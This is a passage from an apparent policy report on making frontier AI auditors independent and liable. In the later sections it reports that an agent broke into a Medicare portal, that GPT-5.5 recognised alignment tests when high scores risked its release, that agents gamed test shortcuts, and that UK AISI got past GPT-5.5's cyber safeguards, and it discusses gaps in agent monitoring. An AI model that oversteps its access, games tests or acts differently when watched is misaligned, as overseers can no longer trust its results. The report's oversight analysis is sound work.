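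An AI auditor needs stronger protection because losing one developer as a client could threaten the whole organisation. A public licensing body could choose some of its board members, and groups that rely on its reports, such as hospitals or insurers, could choose others, with no single group choosing a majority. Terms that end in different years would stop a new government or a dissatisfied donor from replacing everyone at once. The board should be able to dismiss the chief executive, but only a public body or a court should be able to remove a board member, and only for a published reason such as misconduct.

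Developers should have no seats on the auditor's board. This exclusion should cover their directors, employees, large investors and paid advisers, and anyone who recently left those roles. It should also cover non-voting observers, who could learn about an unfavorable finding before it was final and lobby against it. Developers have technical knowledge that an auditor needs, but they can provide it through an advisory panel with published minutes.

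A board with no developers on it could still be timid, because its members may worry about lawsuits or about losing the access they need for the next audit. They should therefore not vote on whether a technical finding is right. The lead auditor and an independent technical reviewer should decide that, and the lead auditor should sign the finding. The board would make sure they followed the proper process and defend them afterwards.

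Publication needs a default rule, because otherwise an adverse report can stay in draft for months. Brundage and colleagues propose sending the full report to the developer's board and relevant executives, and in some cases to regulators. The developer could then publish a summary, with the auditor's statement that it is fair. This protects secrets, but the developer would still control when the public learns of a bad result. It would be safer for the auditor to publish its own conclusion on a date fixed before the audit begins. The auditor could withhold details that would help an attacker, but should say that it has done so. If the two sides disagree about what to remove, an arbitrator can decide, as Brundage and colleagues also propose.

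### Who should receive the report?

The managers who decide when to release a model should not supervise its auditor. They may have promised the model to customers, and they may see an adverse report as a judgement on their own work. Langenbucher argues that an audit committee lets financial auditors raise concerns without fear of retaliation from the executives they examine. A similar committee at an AI developer would choose the auditor (unless a fund or regulator assigned one), agree the scope of the audit and receive the findings before management could ask for changes.

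Such committees are becoming more common, and the White House accord also provides for them. In one survey that Langenbucher cites, 40% of companies had given AI oversight to at least one board committee in 2025, up from 11% a year earlier. She doubts that the audit committee model can simply be copied, because it is hard to find directors who are both independent and knowledgeable about AI. One answer is to give the committee its own technical staff and budget, much as Sarbanes-Oxley lets audit committees hire advisers at the company's expense.

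Shareholders want accurate accounts, so directors who represent them have a good reason to protect the accountant. They don't have the same reason to protect a safety auditor if most of the harm would fall on strangers and delaying a release would cost the company billions. Directors who are independent of management can still want the release to go ahead, and Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't stop audit committee members from owning shares. Anthropic has partly addressed this by giving the right to elect some of its directors to a trust whose members hold no shares in the company.

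The auditor therefore needs a way to report outside the company when the board doesn't act. American financial auditors have had one since 1995. If an auditor finds a serious illegal act and the company doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the SEC itself. An AI auditor could follow the same steps when it finds a severe risk that a developer refuses to fix. But this would require an agency ready to receive the report, and few AI risks are as well defined as an illegal act.

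### Surviving a bad report

In the earlier example, an unfavorable report had a 50% chance of costing the auditor five more years of profit at 2 million a year. If the contract guarantees four of those years, only 2 million is at risk. An honest unfavorable report would then cost the auditor 1 million on average, and the chance of detection needed to deter leniency would fall from 25% to 5%. The pressure returns as the contract runs out and the auditor hopes for another. A single long term with no renewal would prevent this, but a new auditor would have to learn the developer's systems every few years.

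The guarantee has to cover access as well as money. A developer that keeps paying but stops answering questions has in effect dismissed its auditor. The contract should guarantee payment and access until the term ends and let only the independent directors terminate it, for reasons such as a security breach by the auditor. Under EU law, a disagreement over accounting or audit procedures is not a proper ground for dismissing a financial auditor. In the United States, a listed company that changes auditors must announce the change within four business days and disclose recent disagreements, and the former auditor states publicly whether it agrees with the company's account.

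AI contracts could borrow both rules and forbid any clause that stops the auditor from explaining why it left. The developer would still need a fair chance to correct mistakes. Brundage and colleagues would let the developer comment at set points in the audit and keep its objections on record, so readers could see whether the auditor changed a conclusion under pressure. They also want standard terms across the industry, which would make it harder for a developer and its auditor to weaken their contract later.

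### Europe's platform audits

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to a working test of these ideas in a technology industry. Under Article 37, online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The auditor must not have provided the platform with related non-audit services in the previous 12 months and must promise not to do so for 12 months afterwards. It can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee can't depend on the result. The platform must give the auditor access to its data and premises and must not try to influence the outcome.

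The platform still chooses its auditor, and the restriction on the auditor's other work for the platform is narrow. EY audited Google's and Meta's compliance with the Act, although it also audits the accounts of Meta and of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Article 37 permits this because it only rules out non-audit services related to the matters under review. EY may have been perfectly strict, but it risked losing much more than the fee for one compliance audit if it annoyed either company.

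The platforms published the first reports in late November 2024, and the results were harsher than a critic of client-paid auditing might expect. Many platforms received an overall verdict of "negative", which the rules require if a platform fails even one obligation. Each platform must publish its report within three months of receiving it, along with its response to the auditor's recommendations, though it can remove confidential information.

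The reports were less useful on the questions that mattered most. Some auditors declined to reach a conclusion on obligations that the European Commission was already investigating, where outsiders had the most reason for doubt. Auditors also worked partly from benchmarks that the platforms supplied. They can check fairly easily whether a platform answers complaints or publishes a database of its advertisements, but it is much harder to decide whether it has done enough to reduce the risks its service poses to children or elections. Auditors of frontier models would have the same difficulty, and rotation limits and cooling-off periods would not remove it.

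The Commission found some serious problems without the audits. In July 2024, four months before the first audit reports appeared, it told X that it believed the company was breaking the Act. It fined X €120 million in December 2025.

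## What should an auditor stand to lose if it is wrong?

That fine applied only to X. An auditor whose verdict is wrong can lose clients, its reputation or its licence. Whether it must also pay damages depends on who was harmed and how badly the auditor behaved.

The developer that hired the auditor has the most straightforward claim, because the auditor promised it competent work. But to sue over a careless test, the developer would have to argue in court that its own model was dangerous, and its contract may limit the auditor's liability to the fee. A hospital that bought the model because of the certificate has no contract with the auditor. A company whose network the model attacked has no contract with the auditor either, and may never have heard of the certificate.

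The law can also require different degrees of fault. Negligence means taking less care than a competent auditor would, and wilful misconduct roughly means knowingly doing wrong. Strict liability applies however careful the auditor was. The table shows when an auditor would have to pay under each rule if a model it had cleared later caused harm.

| What the auditor did | Strict liability | Negligence | Wilful misconduct |
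|---|---|---|---|
| Tested carefully but missed the flaw | Pays | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Skipped a test that competent auditors run | Pays | Pays | Does not pay |
| Knew about the flaw and hid it | Pays | Pays | Pays |

### Ultramares and the rubber importer

The best-known American case on an auditor's duty to outsiders began in 1924, when the accounting firm Touche, Niven certified the accounts of Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer. The accounts showed a net worth of about $1 million, but the company was insolvent, and about $700,000 that customers supposedly owed it was fictitious. Touche supplied 32 signed copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders but not knowing which lenders. A company called Ultramares relied on one copy to lend Stern money, and lost the money when Stern went bankrupt.

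A jury found Touche negligent and awarded Ultramares about $187,000. In 1931 New York's highest court threw out the negligence claim. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned that if accountants owed a duty of care to everyone who might read their work, one slip could make them liable "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he allowed a new trial for fraud, because signing without any real belief in the figures is worse than making a mistake.

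Many American states have since relaxed the rule and let outsiders sue an auditor for negligence if they belong to a limited group that the auditor knew would rely on its report. This change could expose an AI auditor to such suits if it wrote a report for five named hospitals, but probably not if it published a certificate for anyone to use.

Ultramares lost only money, and courts have been more willing to protect people from physical injury than from financial loss. In 1969 a California appeals court let a woman sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* magazine after she slipped in a pair of shoes that carried its seal of approval, even though the publisher had neither made nor sold them. A model that helped someone attack a hospital's computers could cause both kinds of loss, so an injured patient might have a valid claim against a careless auditor even if the hospital's bank did not.

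### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the approved medical kind. PIP needed a certificate from a notified body to sell the implants in the EU, so it hired the German testing company TÜV Rheinland. PIP went out of business in 2010, so women with its implants looked for someone else who could compensate them.

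Langenbucher describes how courts in two countries then disagreed about TÜV's responsibility. A German patient argued that TÜV had made no unannounced inspections, and that a look at PIP's invoices and delivery notes would have exposed the fraud. In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a notified body had no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read a manufacturer's business records. It agreed that the certification rules existed to protect patients, but said that whether patients could claim damages depended on national law. In June Germany's highest civil court cleared TÜV, holding that TÜV could rely on the documents PIP supplied. French courts found TÜV negligent for issuing the same certificates, which made compensation possible for thousands of women.

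The German result shows how much an auditor's liability depends on what the rules tell it to check. After the scandal the EU began to require unannounced visits, so a notified body that skips them today would find it much harder to defend itself. An AI auditor working under a law that required no specific tests could likewise argue that it had no duty to look where the problem was.

PIP's insurance policy covered only harm in France, and in 2020 the Court of Justice ruled that the EU's ban on discrimination by nationality did not entitle a German patient to claim under the policy. The EU's AI Act requires notified bodies to carry liability insurance, but doesn't make clear whether that insurance must cover claims by injured third parties or only claims by the developer. Langenbucher thinks the narrower reading is more likely. The EU's revised product liability law treats AI developers as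 manufacturers but does not cover the bodies that certify their systems, so a person harmed by a wrongly certified model would again depend on national courts to hold the certifier liable.

### When the auditor can't pay

Suppose an AI auditor has $50 million in capital and a 1% chance of wrongly clearing a system that causes $10 billion in harm. Society's expected loss is $100 million. The auditor can't lose more than it owns, so its expected liability is at most $0.5 million. It is judgment-proof, because even if a court ordered it to pay the full $10 billion, the victims would recover only half a cent on the dollar. A well-funded non-profit would be in much the same position, even one with METR's $71 million in recent commitments.

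Suppose that extra testing would cost 5 million and halve the chance of a wrong clearance. It would save society 50 million on average, so it is well worth doing. Under strict liability, however, it would save the auditor only 0.25 million. A negligence rule gives the auditor a slightly better reason to test, because an auditor that has taken proper care owes nothing even if disaster follows. Testing would then save the auditor the whole 0.5 million it would otherwise expect to pay, but that is only a tenth of what the testing costs.

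The extra testing would pay for itself only if the auditor had at least 500 million at stake under negligence, or 1 billion under strict liability. So when an auditor has limited money, negligence can encourage more care than strict liability, even though it looks milder, as long as courts can tell what proper care would have been. Under either rule, the threat of damages gives a small auditor little reason to be careful unless someone with more money backs the auditor.

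### Should an auditor pay for honest mistakes?

Most of the respectable arguments for strict liability come from debates about financial auditors. Under strict liability, courts would not have to decide what a reasonable auditor should have done. An auditor and its client can't sign away outsiders' claims, and outsiders may be more willing to sue than a client who was happy with a lenient report. Auditors would also charge risky clients more, which might push the most reckless out of the market.

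Langenbucher accepts that strict liability should work this way in theory, but argues that it suits AI auditors badly. Her first concern is that the standards are unsettled. Accountants largely agree on what "materiality" means, whereas AI researchers and lawyers still dispute terms such as "fairness" and "explainability". Nobody can predict how a court will rule on a standard that is still changing, so lawsuits and insurance become expensive. An auditor afraid of being sued might then recommend far more precautions than the risk justifies.

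She also expects the public to read too much into certificates. An auditor may have checked only one question, such as whether a hiring tool is biased, with limited access to the model and its data. Customers may still take its certificate as approval of the whole product. Strict liability would then fall on an auditor that had little chance of finding the flaw, even though the developer could have fixed it at lower cost.

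Another objection to making auditors liable is that careful developers would have to pay for reckless ones. This objection is weaker than it seems, because it assumes an auditor that can't tell the two apart, and such an auditor isn't worth hiring. Suppose nine out of ten developers are careful and would each cost their auditor 1 million in expected claims, while the tenth is reckless and would cost it 21 million. An auditor that can't tell which one is reckless has to charge each of them 3 million to cover its claims. The careful developers would then pay three times what their own risk justifies, and some might leave the market.

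Langenbucher would rely instead on accreditation, independence rules, and publication of auditors' methods. Her examples come mostly from hiring, credit and product safety, where a certificate often covers a single legal question. Her point about limited access is weaker for frontier models if a law gives the auditor access to the developer's records, staff and systems. An auditor can also narrow public expectations by stating plainly what it tested. She observes that a new audit firm with no reputation to protect may find it rational to please its clients, which is a reason to give new firms more to lose. Her arguments count against making auditors pay for mistakes they made despite taking care, but they do little to weaken the case for making them pay when they were careless.

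### Immunity under the FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would go much further in the auditor's favour. Section 5(q) of the bill would make a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) immune from all claims for loss resulting from a catastrophic risk of a model it assessed. The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. On a natural reading, victims could still sue a careless IVO under state law over an accident that killed 40 people, but not over one that killed 60.

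The only exception is for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from a 2005 law that protects makers of emergency vaccines and drugs. The IVO must have acted intentionally to achieve a wrongful purpose, known that it had no legal or factual justification, and disregarded a known or obvious risk so great that harm was highly likely to outweigh any benefit. The victim must prove by clear and convincing evidence that the misconduct occurred and that it caused the injury. Most civil cases require only that a claim is more likely true than not.

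Two further rules narrow the exception. An IVO can't be guilty of wilful misconduct, as a matter of law, if it complied with its duties under the bill and with the regulator's rules and recommendations. Victims also can't demand the IVO's internal documents until it has had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case and the court has ruled on any such request. They would therefore have to make a plausible case about what the auditor knew without having seen its emails.

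The immunity provision has attracted little attention. A summary of the June 2026 discussion draft from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, mentioned that IVOs would be immune. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, called this a liability shield. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the July bill describes IVOs' duties in some detail but omits the immunity.

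The best reason for the immunity is that without it there might be no IVOs. Few organisations can assess frontier models, most of them are small, and a single lawsuit after a catastrophe could put any of them out of business, even if they won. Under the bill, the largest developers would have to hire an IVO only after the government had licensed one with room for new clients, so if fear of lawsuits kept every candidate away, the requirement would never take effect.

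Jurors would also have to judge an IVO's decision in hindsight. Under the bill, an IVO assesses whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh it. A reasonable assessment could look reckless after a disaster. The bill preserves the developer's liability under ordinary state law, and the developer has more money and more control over the model than its auditor. Since a small auditor could pay only a tiny part of a catastrophic loss, the immunity would take little from most victims.

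IVOs would also still risk losing their licences, under a rule close to strict liability. The government would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out not to be acceptably safe, however careful the IVO had been, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the bill, relies on this threat and on the market. He expects developers to avoid an IVO with a reputation for being slow, incompetent or expensive, but an IVO could be none of these and still be lenient.

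In the earlier example, the risk of losing a licence worth 100 million in future profits would add only 1 million to the expected cost of a wrongful clearance, which would raise the value of extra testing by 0.5 million. The threat of losing the licence would be stronger if officials often caught bad assessments before anything went wrong.

The property rule is the hardest part of the immunity to defend. Suppose an IVO knowingly signed a false report, and the model then caused $5 billion in damage to computer systems without seriously injuring anyone. No victim could sue the IVO. The bill forbids IVOs from making knowing misrepresentations but sets no fines for IVOs, although it sets fines of up to $1 million a day for developers. Prosecutors could probably use the general law against lying to the government, but that would not compensate anyone.

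The 2005 law on vaccines and drugs also gives injured people access to a federal compensation fund, but section 5(q) provides no such fund. If the developer collapsed as PIP did, its victims might have nobody left to sue.

The fear of ruinous lawsuits is a better reason to cap damages than to grant immunity. Germany already caps what financial auditors owe the companies they audit. After the payments company Wirecard collapsed in an accounting scandal, Germany raised those caps and removed them for gross negligence, but gave investors no new right to sue. A similar law for IVOs could make them liable to victims for negligence up to a fixed amount, require them to insure for that amount, and remove the cap for deliberate wrongdoing. A cap of 500 million would be just high enough to make the extra testing in the example worthwhile, provided the insurer charged careless auditors noticeably higher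 premiums.

### What a certificate does for the developer

The FRONTIER Act protects the auditor, but other proposals would protect developers that obtain a certificate. California's SB 813, which failed in the 2026 session, would have protected developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general.

Suppose a developer could spend 3 million on a precaution that would reduce expected harm to other people by 20 million. If it has to pay for that harm, it will buy the precaution. If it is completely shielded from liability, it will buy the precaution only if the certificate requires it, so safety depends on whether the certifier thought of the precaution and was willing to insist on it.

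Connecticut chose weaker protection in the pilot programme it authorised in May 2026. Weil describes its certificate as helping companies in court without entirely shielding them. If such a certificate halved the victims' chance of winning, the precaution would still save the developer 10 million, so the developer would still spend 3 million on it. The developer would no longer take a precaution that cost 12 million, even though society would gain from it. Partial protection therefore leaves developers with an incentive to take inexpensive precautions but weakens their incentive to take costly ones.

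The main argument for any such protection is that it persuades developers to accept audits they could refuse. Fathom wants "legal clarity" to be one of the rewards in a voluntary system for ordinary harms to people and property, but it thinks participation should be compulsory for catastrophic risks. Developers need no reward for accepting an audit they can't refuse, so this argument for protection doesn't apply to catastrophic risks.

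A certificate can help a manufacturer in court even without a special law. Under the EU's revised product liability rules, judges must sometimes presume that a product was defective if the victim would find this excessively difficult to prove. Langenbucher points out that an auditor's documentation can help the manufacturer rebut that presumption, and that the manufacturer may also be able to recover some of its losses from the auditor. That seems a fair use of an audit, as long as the court can examine the audit's quality.

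The FRONTIER Act bars states from placing certain new obligations on AI developers, but it doesn't appear to stop them from giving developers new defences. A state could therefore shield a certified developer while federal law shielded the IVO that certified it, and the victims of a catastrophe would have no one to sue.

### Making insurers the auditors

Weil would have insurers do the auditor's job. Developers would have to buy liability insurance for harm to others, and insurers would assess each developer before covering it. An insurer that underestimated the risk would lose money on claims, and one that exaggerated it would lose the client to a competitor. Fire insurers had a similar interest in honest testing when they backed Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s. Today, car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians.

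The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO, or pay an independent firm to do the evaluation. That firm would work for a client that loses money if the assessment is wrong, whereas an IVO works for a client that wants to pass. The insurer would also have a reason to keep watching after the sale, because it could lose money for as long as the policy lasted. If it found a problem, it could refuse to continue the cover until the developer fixed it.

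Insurance would also cover damages that developers could not pay themselves. A company that would go bankrupt after a disaster causing 10 billion in damage has little reason to buy 10 billion of cover, since most of the benefit would go to its victims. Weil would therefore make the insurance compulsory and give no legal immunity in return.

Weil argues that the government's job would be fairly simple, because officials would decide how much insurance developers need in different circumstances and check that insurers can pay, but would not have to judge which models are safe. This probably understates the difficulty. To set the minimum coverage for a model that can break into hardened computer systems, officials would need some idea of how much damage it could do.

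Insurers have little history of AI disasters to learn from, but they covered satellites before many had failed and nuclear reactors before any had melted down. Weil expects them to base premiums on what they can observe, such as the computing power used in training, safety test results, and how widely the developer releases its models. They would charge more where they were unsure, so a developer could reduce its premium by becoming easier to inspect.

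AI also changes faster than most insured activities. Under Weil's plan, a policy would last a year and cover the developer instead of a particular model. Minor updates would fall under the existing policy. The developer would need a fresh assessment for a new frontier training run, a decision to publish a model's weights, or the appearance of capabilities beyond those already tested.

Weil notes that companies raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford insurance premiums. If a developer had to slow down because no insurer would cover its practices at a price it could afford, Weil would count that as the system working. This argument is convincing when the price reflects a real danger, but less so when it mostly reflects the insurer's ignorance.

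Insurance can also be useful without covering the whole loss. In the earlier example, an insurer with 2 billion at stake would save 10 million on average from the extra testing, twice what the testing costs. But the insurer would need at least 6 billion at stake to break even on a precaution that had the same effect and cost 30 million, even though society would still gain from it.

### Catastrophes no insurer can cover

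Weil concedes that the plan can't handle the worst risks. COVID-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and an AI catastrophe could cost as much or more. An insurer can cover a larger loss than an auditor can, but it would go bankrupt long before it paid a claim of that size, so it has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about the part it could never cover.

For these risks, Weil would make insurers disclose their assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep some direct public oversight. Weil also suggests making every frontier developer pay a share of the damage from any catastrophe that one of them causes, which would give developers a financial interest in one another's safety. American nuclear operators already have a similar arrangement, in which an accident at one reactor can lead to a bill for all the others. But the United States has more than 90 reactors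 to share the cost and only a handful of frontier developers. A weak company might also take bigger risks if it knew that richer rivals would pay for most of the damage.

The government could also cover losses above the insurers' limit, as it does for terrorism. The terrorism programme is capped at $100 billion a year, less than 1% of the estimated cost of COVID-19, though Congress could set a higher cap for AI. A public guarantee would compensate victims, but it would do little for safety unless developers paid a realistic price for it.

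Another of Weil's remedies is to punish near misses. Suppose a developer's practices create a 1% chance of a $10 billion catastrophe and a 10% chance of an incident that almost becomes one. If a court awarded $1 billion in punitive damages after each near miss, the developer would bear an expected cost of $100 million, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. The company could pay the $1 billion penalty, and the court could impose it before anyone died. But outsiders often learn about near misses from the developer, which would be much less willing to report one if it risked a billion-dollar penalty. This remedy would need a strict duty to report incidents and serious punishment for hiding them.

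Weil also expects ordinary insurance to reduce extreme risks indirectly, because many precautions against ordinary harms also help prevent extreme ones. The Hugging Face incident involved weakened safeguards and a failure of containment, and Weil argues that the worst scenarios would involve the same kinds of failure. This is plausible for security and monitoring, but less clear for a model that behaves well until it has an opportunity to do enormous damage, since an insurer might see years of low claims and reduce the premium.

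### Would insurers do the job?

Having money at risk doesn't always make a company careful. AIG, one of the world's largest insurers, sold protection against losses on mortgage securities and needed a government rescue in 2008. Insurers can also collect premiums while doing little to prevent harm. The law professors Tom Baker and Sean Griffith interviewed people in the market for directors' liability insurance and found that insurers hardly monitored the companies they covered. Weil accepts that bearing risk is not enough by itself and wants insurers to hold adequate capital and developers to pay part of each loss.

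Insurers already sell cover for smaller AI risks. The reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. According to Weil, underwriters at Lloyd's of London back policies against chatbot errors, and some cyber insurers now cover security failures and fraud involving AI. But these policies mostly protect businesses that use AI, and they provide much less cover than a frontier developer would need.

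Other insurers have been moving away from the risk. In late 2025 AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some business policies, although AIG said it had no immediate plans to use the exclusions. Around the same time, the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the matter put the figure much lower. Even $300 million is only 3% of the $10 billion loss in the example.

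Insurers worry most about many claims arriving together. An executive at the insurance broker Aon said the industry could pay for a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not for an AI provider's mistake that led to thousands of losses at once. Car insurers can rely on most of their customers not crashing on the same day. But if 10,000 insured businesses used the same AI model and one flaw cost each of them $1 million, their insurers would owe $10 billion.

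If a compulsory scheme required more cover than insurers were willing to sell, it would in effect ban frontier development, even by careful developers. A legislature could start with a minimum that insurers can already supply and raise it each year, but in the first years insurers would have too little at stake to pay for much testing.

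## Can a separate auditor still depend on the developer?

Any certifier would have to learn about a model from the company that built it, even an insurer with billions at stake or a body with its own owners, income, board and legal exposure. The FAA could have refused to approve the 737 MAX, but it relied on Boeing for the facts about MCAS. An AI auditor needs the developer's permission to examine unreleased models and private records. It may also borrow the developer's testing methods and use the developer's models for some of the audit work.

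### What an auditor can see

Anyone with an account can prove that a model has a flaw by making it misbehave, but failing to find a flaw proves much less. If the model refuses a dangerous request, the refusal might come from the model or from a separate filter that the company could change at any time, and a member of the public can't tell which. The public also can't test what the company runs internally. The agent that broke into the Medicare portal ran without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so testing those models would have revealed little about it.

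Deeper technical access answers some of these questions. An auditor can test the model with its filters switched off to measure what it could do if they failed. Reading the model's written reasoning can also change how an auditor interprets a result. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to expect that high scores might block its release or lead to the removal of a skill. The model still answered correctly, which would have reassured an auditor who saw only its answers. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning showed signs that it recognised a test of its alignment, compared with none in a version without that incentive. When a model recognises that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weaker evidence of how it behaves at other times.

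An auditor can use internal records and staff interviews to learn how a company works. Release checklists can show whether managers followed their own rules, and engineers can explain what happens when a deadline is close. Records and interviews can also reveal which models exist. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit can be right about a company's best-known product and miss a riskier research model or a version customised for one client. *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) reports that two outsiders with access to OpenAI's code, internal documents and about a dozen of its staff found gaps, and the company has since made changes.

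### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. The table lists their January 2026 estimates of when each level would be feasible.

| Level | What the auditor needs | What it can find | What it can still miss | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks with several versions of one system, with filters on and off, and some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, and obvious gaps in safeguards | Abilities that are harder to bring out, and anything the company hides | Already |
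| AAL-2, moderate | Months with one or more systems, plus test logs, records of computing use and safety decisions, and interviews across the company | Careless practice and selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Years of continuous monitoring, full access to every model, and authority to examine anything | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027, with significant investment |
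| AAL-4, very high | Continuous verification through tamper-evident logs, hardware checks and short-notice inspections by several teams | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade the checks | Possibly late 2027, with significant investment |

At AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the developer's word for anything it can't test. It might conclude that it found no evidence in three weeks of testing that a system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2 the auditor repeats a sample of the developer's own tests and checks that the model it examined is the one customers use. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies.

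AAL-2 now looks achievable if the company allows it. In October, for example, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to its employees'. But even an AAL-2 audit assumes that the developer is not actively deceiving the auditor. AAL-3 mostly removes that assumption, and it also requires someone other than the audited company to pay.

The paper's rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, at least $1 million for AAL-2, and several million a year for the two highest levels. The last figure may be far too low, since Anthropic expects to invest an average of at least $200 million a year in its arrangement with Accenture.

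Developers have a legitimate reason to limit access, because a leak could give the model to a rival or a hostile government. Auditors can reduce this danger by working on the company's premises or on monitored computers. The non-profit OpenMined has tested software with Anthropic and UK AISI that keeps each side's secrets from the other during an evaluation, but so far only on small systems that customers don't use. The auditor's tests should also be secret, because a developer that can watch them could train its next model to pass them.

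An auditor without a statutory right of access can still count a refusal against the developer. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw an adverse conclusion when a company withholds information without a good reason, as financial auditors do. This works only if the auditor can publish that conclusion, which is another reason to settle publication rules before the audit begins.

### The same model, a different score

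Access to a model doesn't guarantee a meaningful test of it. A model that works as an agent depends on its harness, the software that gives it instructions, tools and memory and lets it retry failed steps. OpenAI advised evaluators in May 2026 to report the harness and the budget along with the score, because either can change the result. When UK AISI raised the token budget in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the largest budget. An auditor who stopped at 10 million tokens would have understated what the model could do.

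Results also depend on how the tests are scored. METR estimates the longest task an AI agent can complete at a given level of reliability, measuring a task's length by the time it takes a person. Its first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from exploiting shortcuts in the tests, and without those the estimate fell to about 6 hours. The estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol varied far more. One scoring method gave more than 270 hours, and METR considered none of its three estimates robust, according to eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*.

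A developer that supplies the auditor's tokens can indirectly influence the results. A small allowance could make a dangerous model look safe even if nobody alters the report. OpenAI's guidance calls such avoidable underestimates a failure of measurement, but it also warns that a test of safeguards can exaggerate a problem if the evaluator spends more than a realistic attacker would. That warning is reasonable, but somebody has to decide what a realistic attacker would spend, and a low figure favors the developer. The auditor should make that decision and explain it.

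### Borrowed methods

The people who know best how to bring out a model's abilities usually work for the company that trained it. OpenAI gives outside evaluators guidance on how to do this, and asks those measuring capability to run at least a baseline test through Codex, its programming agent. UK AISI used Codex to build its setup for testing GPT-5.5's safeguards.

An audit would often be worse without the developer's help, and an auditor can accept that help without doing whatever the developer wants. UK AISI, for example, found a way past GPT-5.5's safeguards that worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, all of which OpenAI had supplied. But an auditor who starts from the developer's list of dangers may test each one thoroughly and never look for a danger the developer hadn't considered.

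An auditor can depend even more heavily on a developer's methods when a test is expensive. Before publishing its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tried to estimate how dangerous a malicious user could make them through retraining. According to OpenAI's account of its external testing, it asked outside assessors to review its methods and results rather than repeat the work.

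The assessors spent several weeks on the material and recommended improvements. A reviewer is more likely to spot a weak step in someone else's experiment than to notice that an experiment is missing.

Auditors can also absorb a developer's assumptions without having a contract with it. They use the same benchmarks and read the same papers as developers, and some used to work for them. OpenAI hopes its guidance will inform national and international standards. If it does, auditors with no financial connection to OpenAI will use parts of its approach.

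Brundage and colleagues want auditors to choose their own measures and criteria instead of checking the ones a company has selected. Stein and colleagues suggest developing tests on open models, which doesn't require a developer's permission, and then applying those tests to closed models. They also want public institutes to build expertise by carrying out audits themselves, and estimate that a large jurisdiction such as the EU or the United States might need hundreds of staff to do this.

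### When both checks miss the same defect

Suppose a model has 1,000 defects, and the developer and the auditor each miss 10% of them. The developer misses 100. If the auditor's mistakes are independent of the developer's, the auditor misses 10 of those 100, so 1% of all defects pass both checks. If the auditor uses similar methods and misses 60 of those 100, 6% of all defects pass both checks.

The auditor misses 10% of the defects in both cases. In the second, it misses those 60 defects and another 40 that the developer had already caught. A client comparing the two auditors by accuracy would see no difference, although the second leaves six times as many defects in the finished model.

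A less accurate auditor can be the better second check if its errors are more independent of the developer's. If the developer misses 10% of defects and the auditor independently misses 20%, only 2% get past both. This assumes that someone acts on every defect either of them finds.

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) gives the general formula. If the two checkers miss shares *p* and *q* of the defects, and *ρ* is the correlation between their mistakes, both miss a share of *pq* + *ρ*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*)). When each misses 10%, that share is 1% plus 9% times the correlation, so the 6% in the example implies a correlation of about 0.56. If the correlation were perfect, both would miss the same 10%, and the auditor would catch nothing the developer had missed.

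### Do AI judges favour their own work?

Auditors increasingly need AI to do the checking. OpenAI reviewed billions of runs before it recorded the Medicare breach, more than any team of people could read. An auditor might use one model to evaluate another's outputs, or even use a model to evaluate its own.

In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested eight recent models on 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question, then ranked all eight answers without being shown which model wrote each one. On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 positions higher than the other models placed it. This bias ranged from 0.32 positions for one of the Qwen models to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

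Hiding the models' names did not reduce the bias. On 200 of the questions, the average bias was 1.24 ranking positions with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown, so the models were probably responding to something familiar in the answers, such as their style. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so the study shows that models rank their own answers higher than other models rank them, but not which rankings were medically right.

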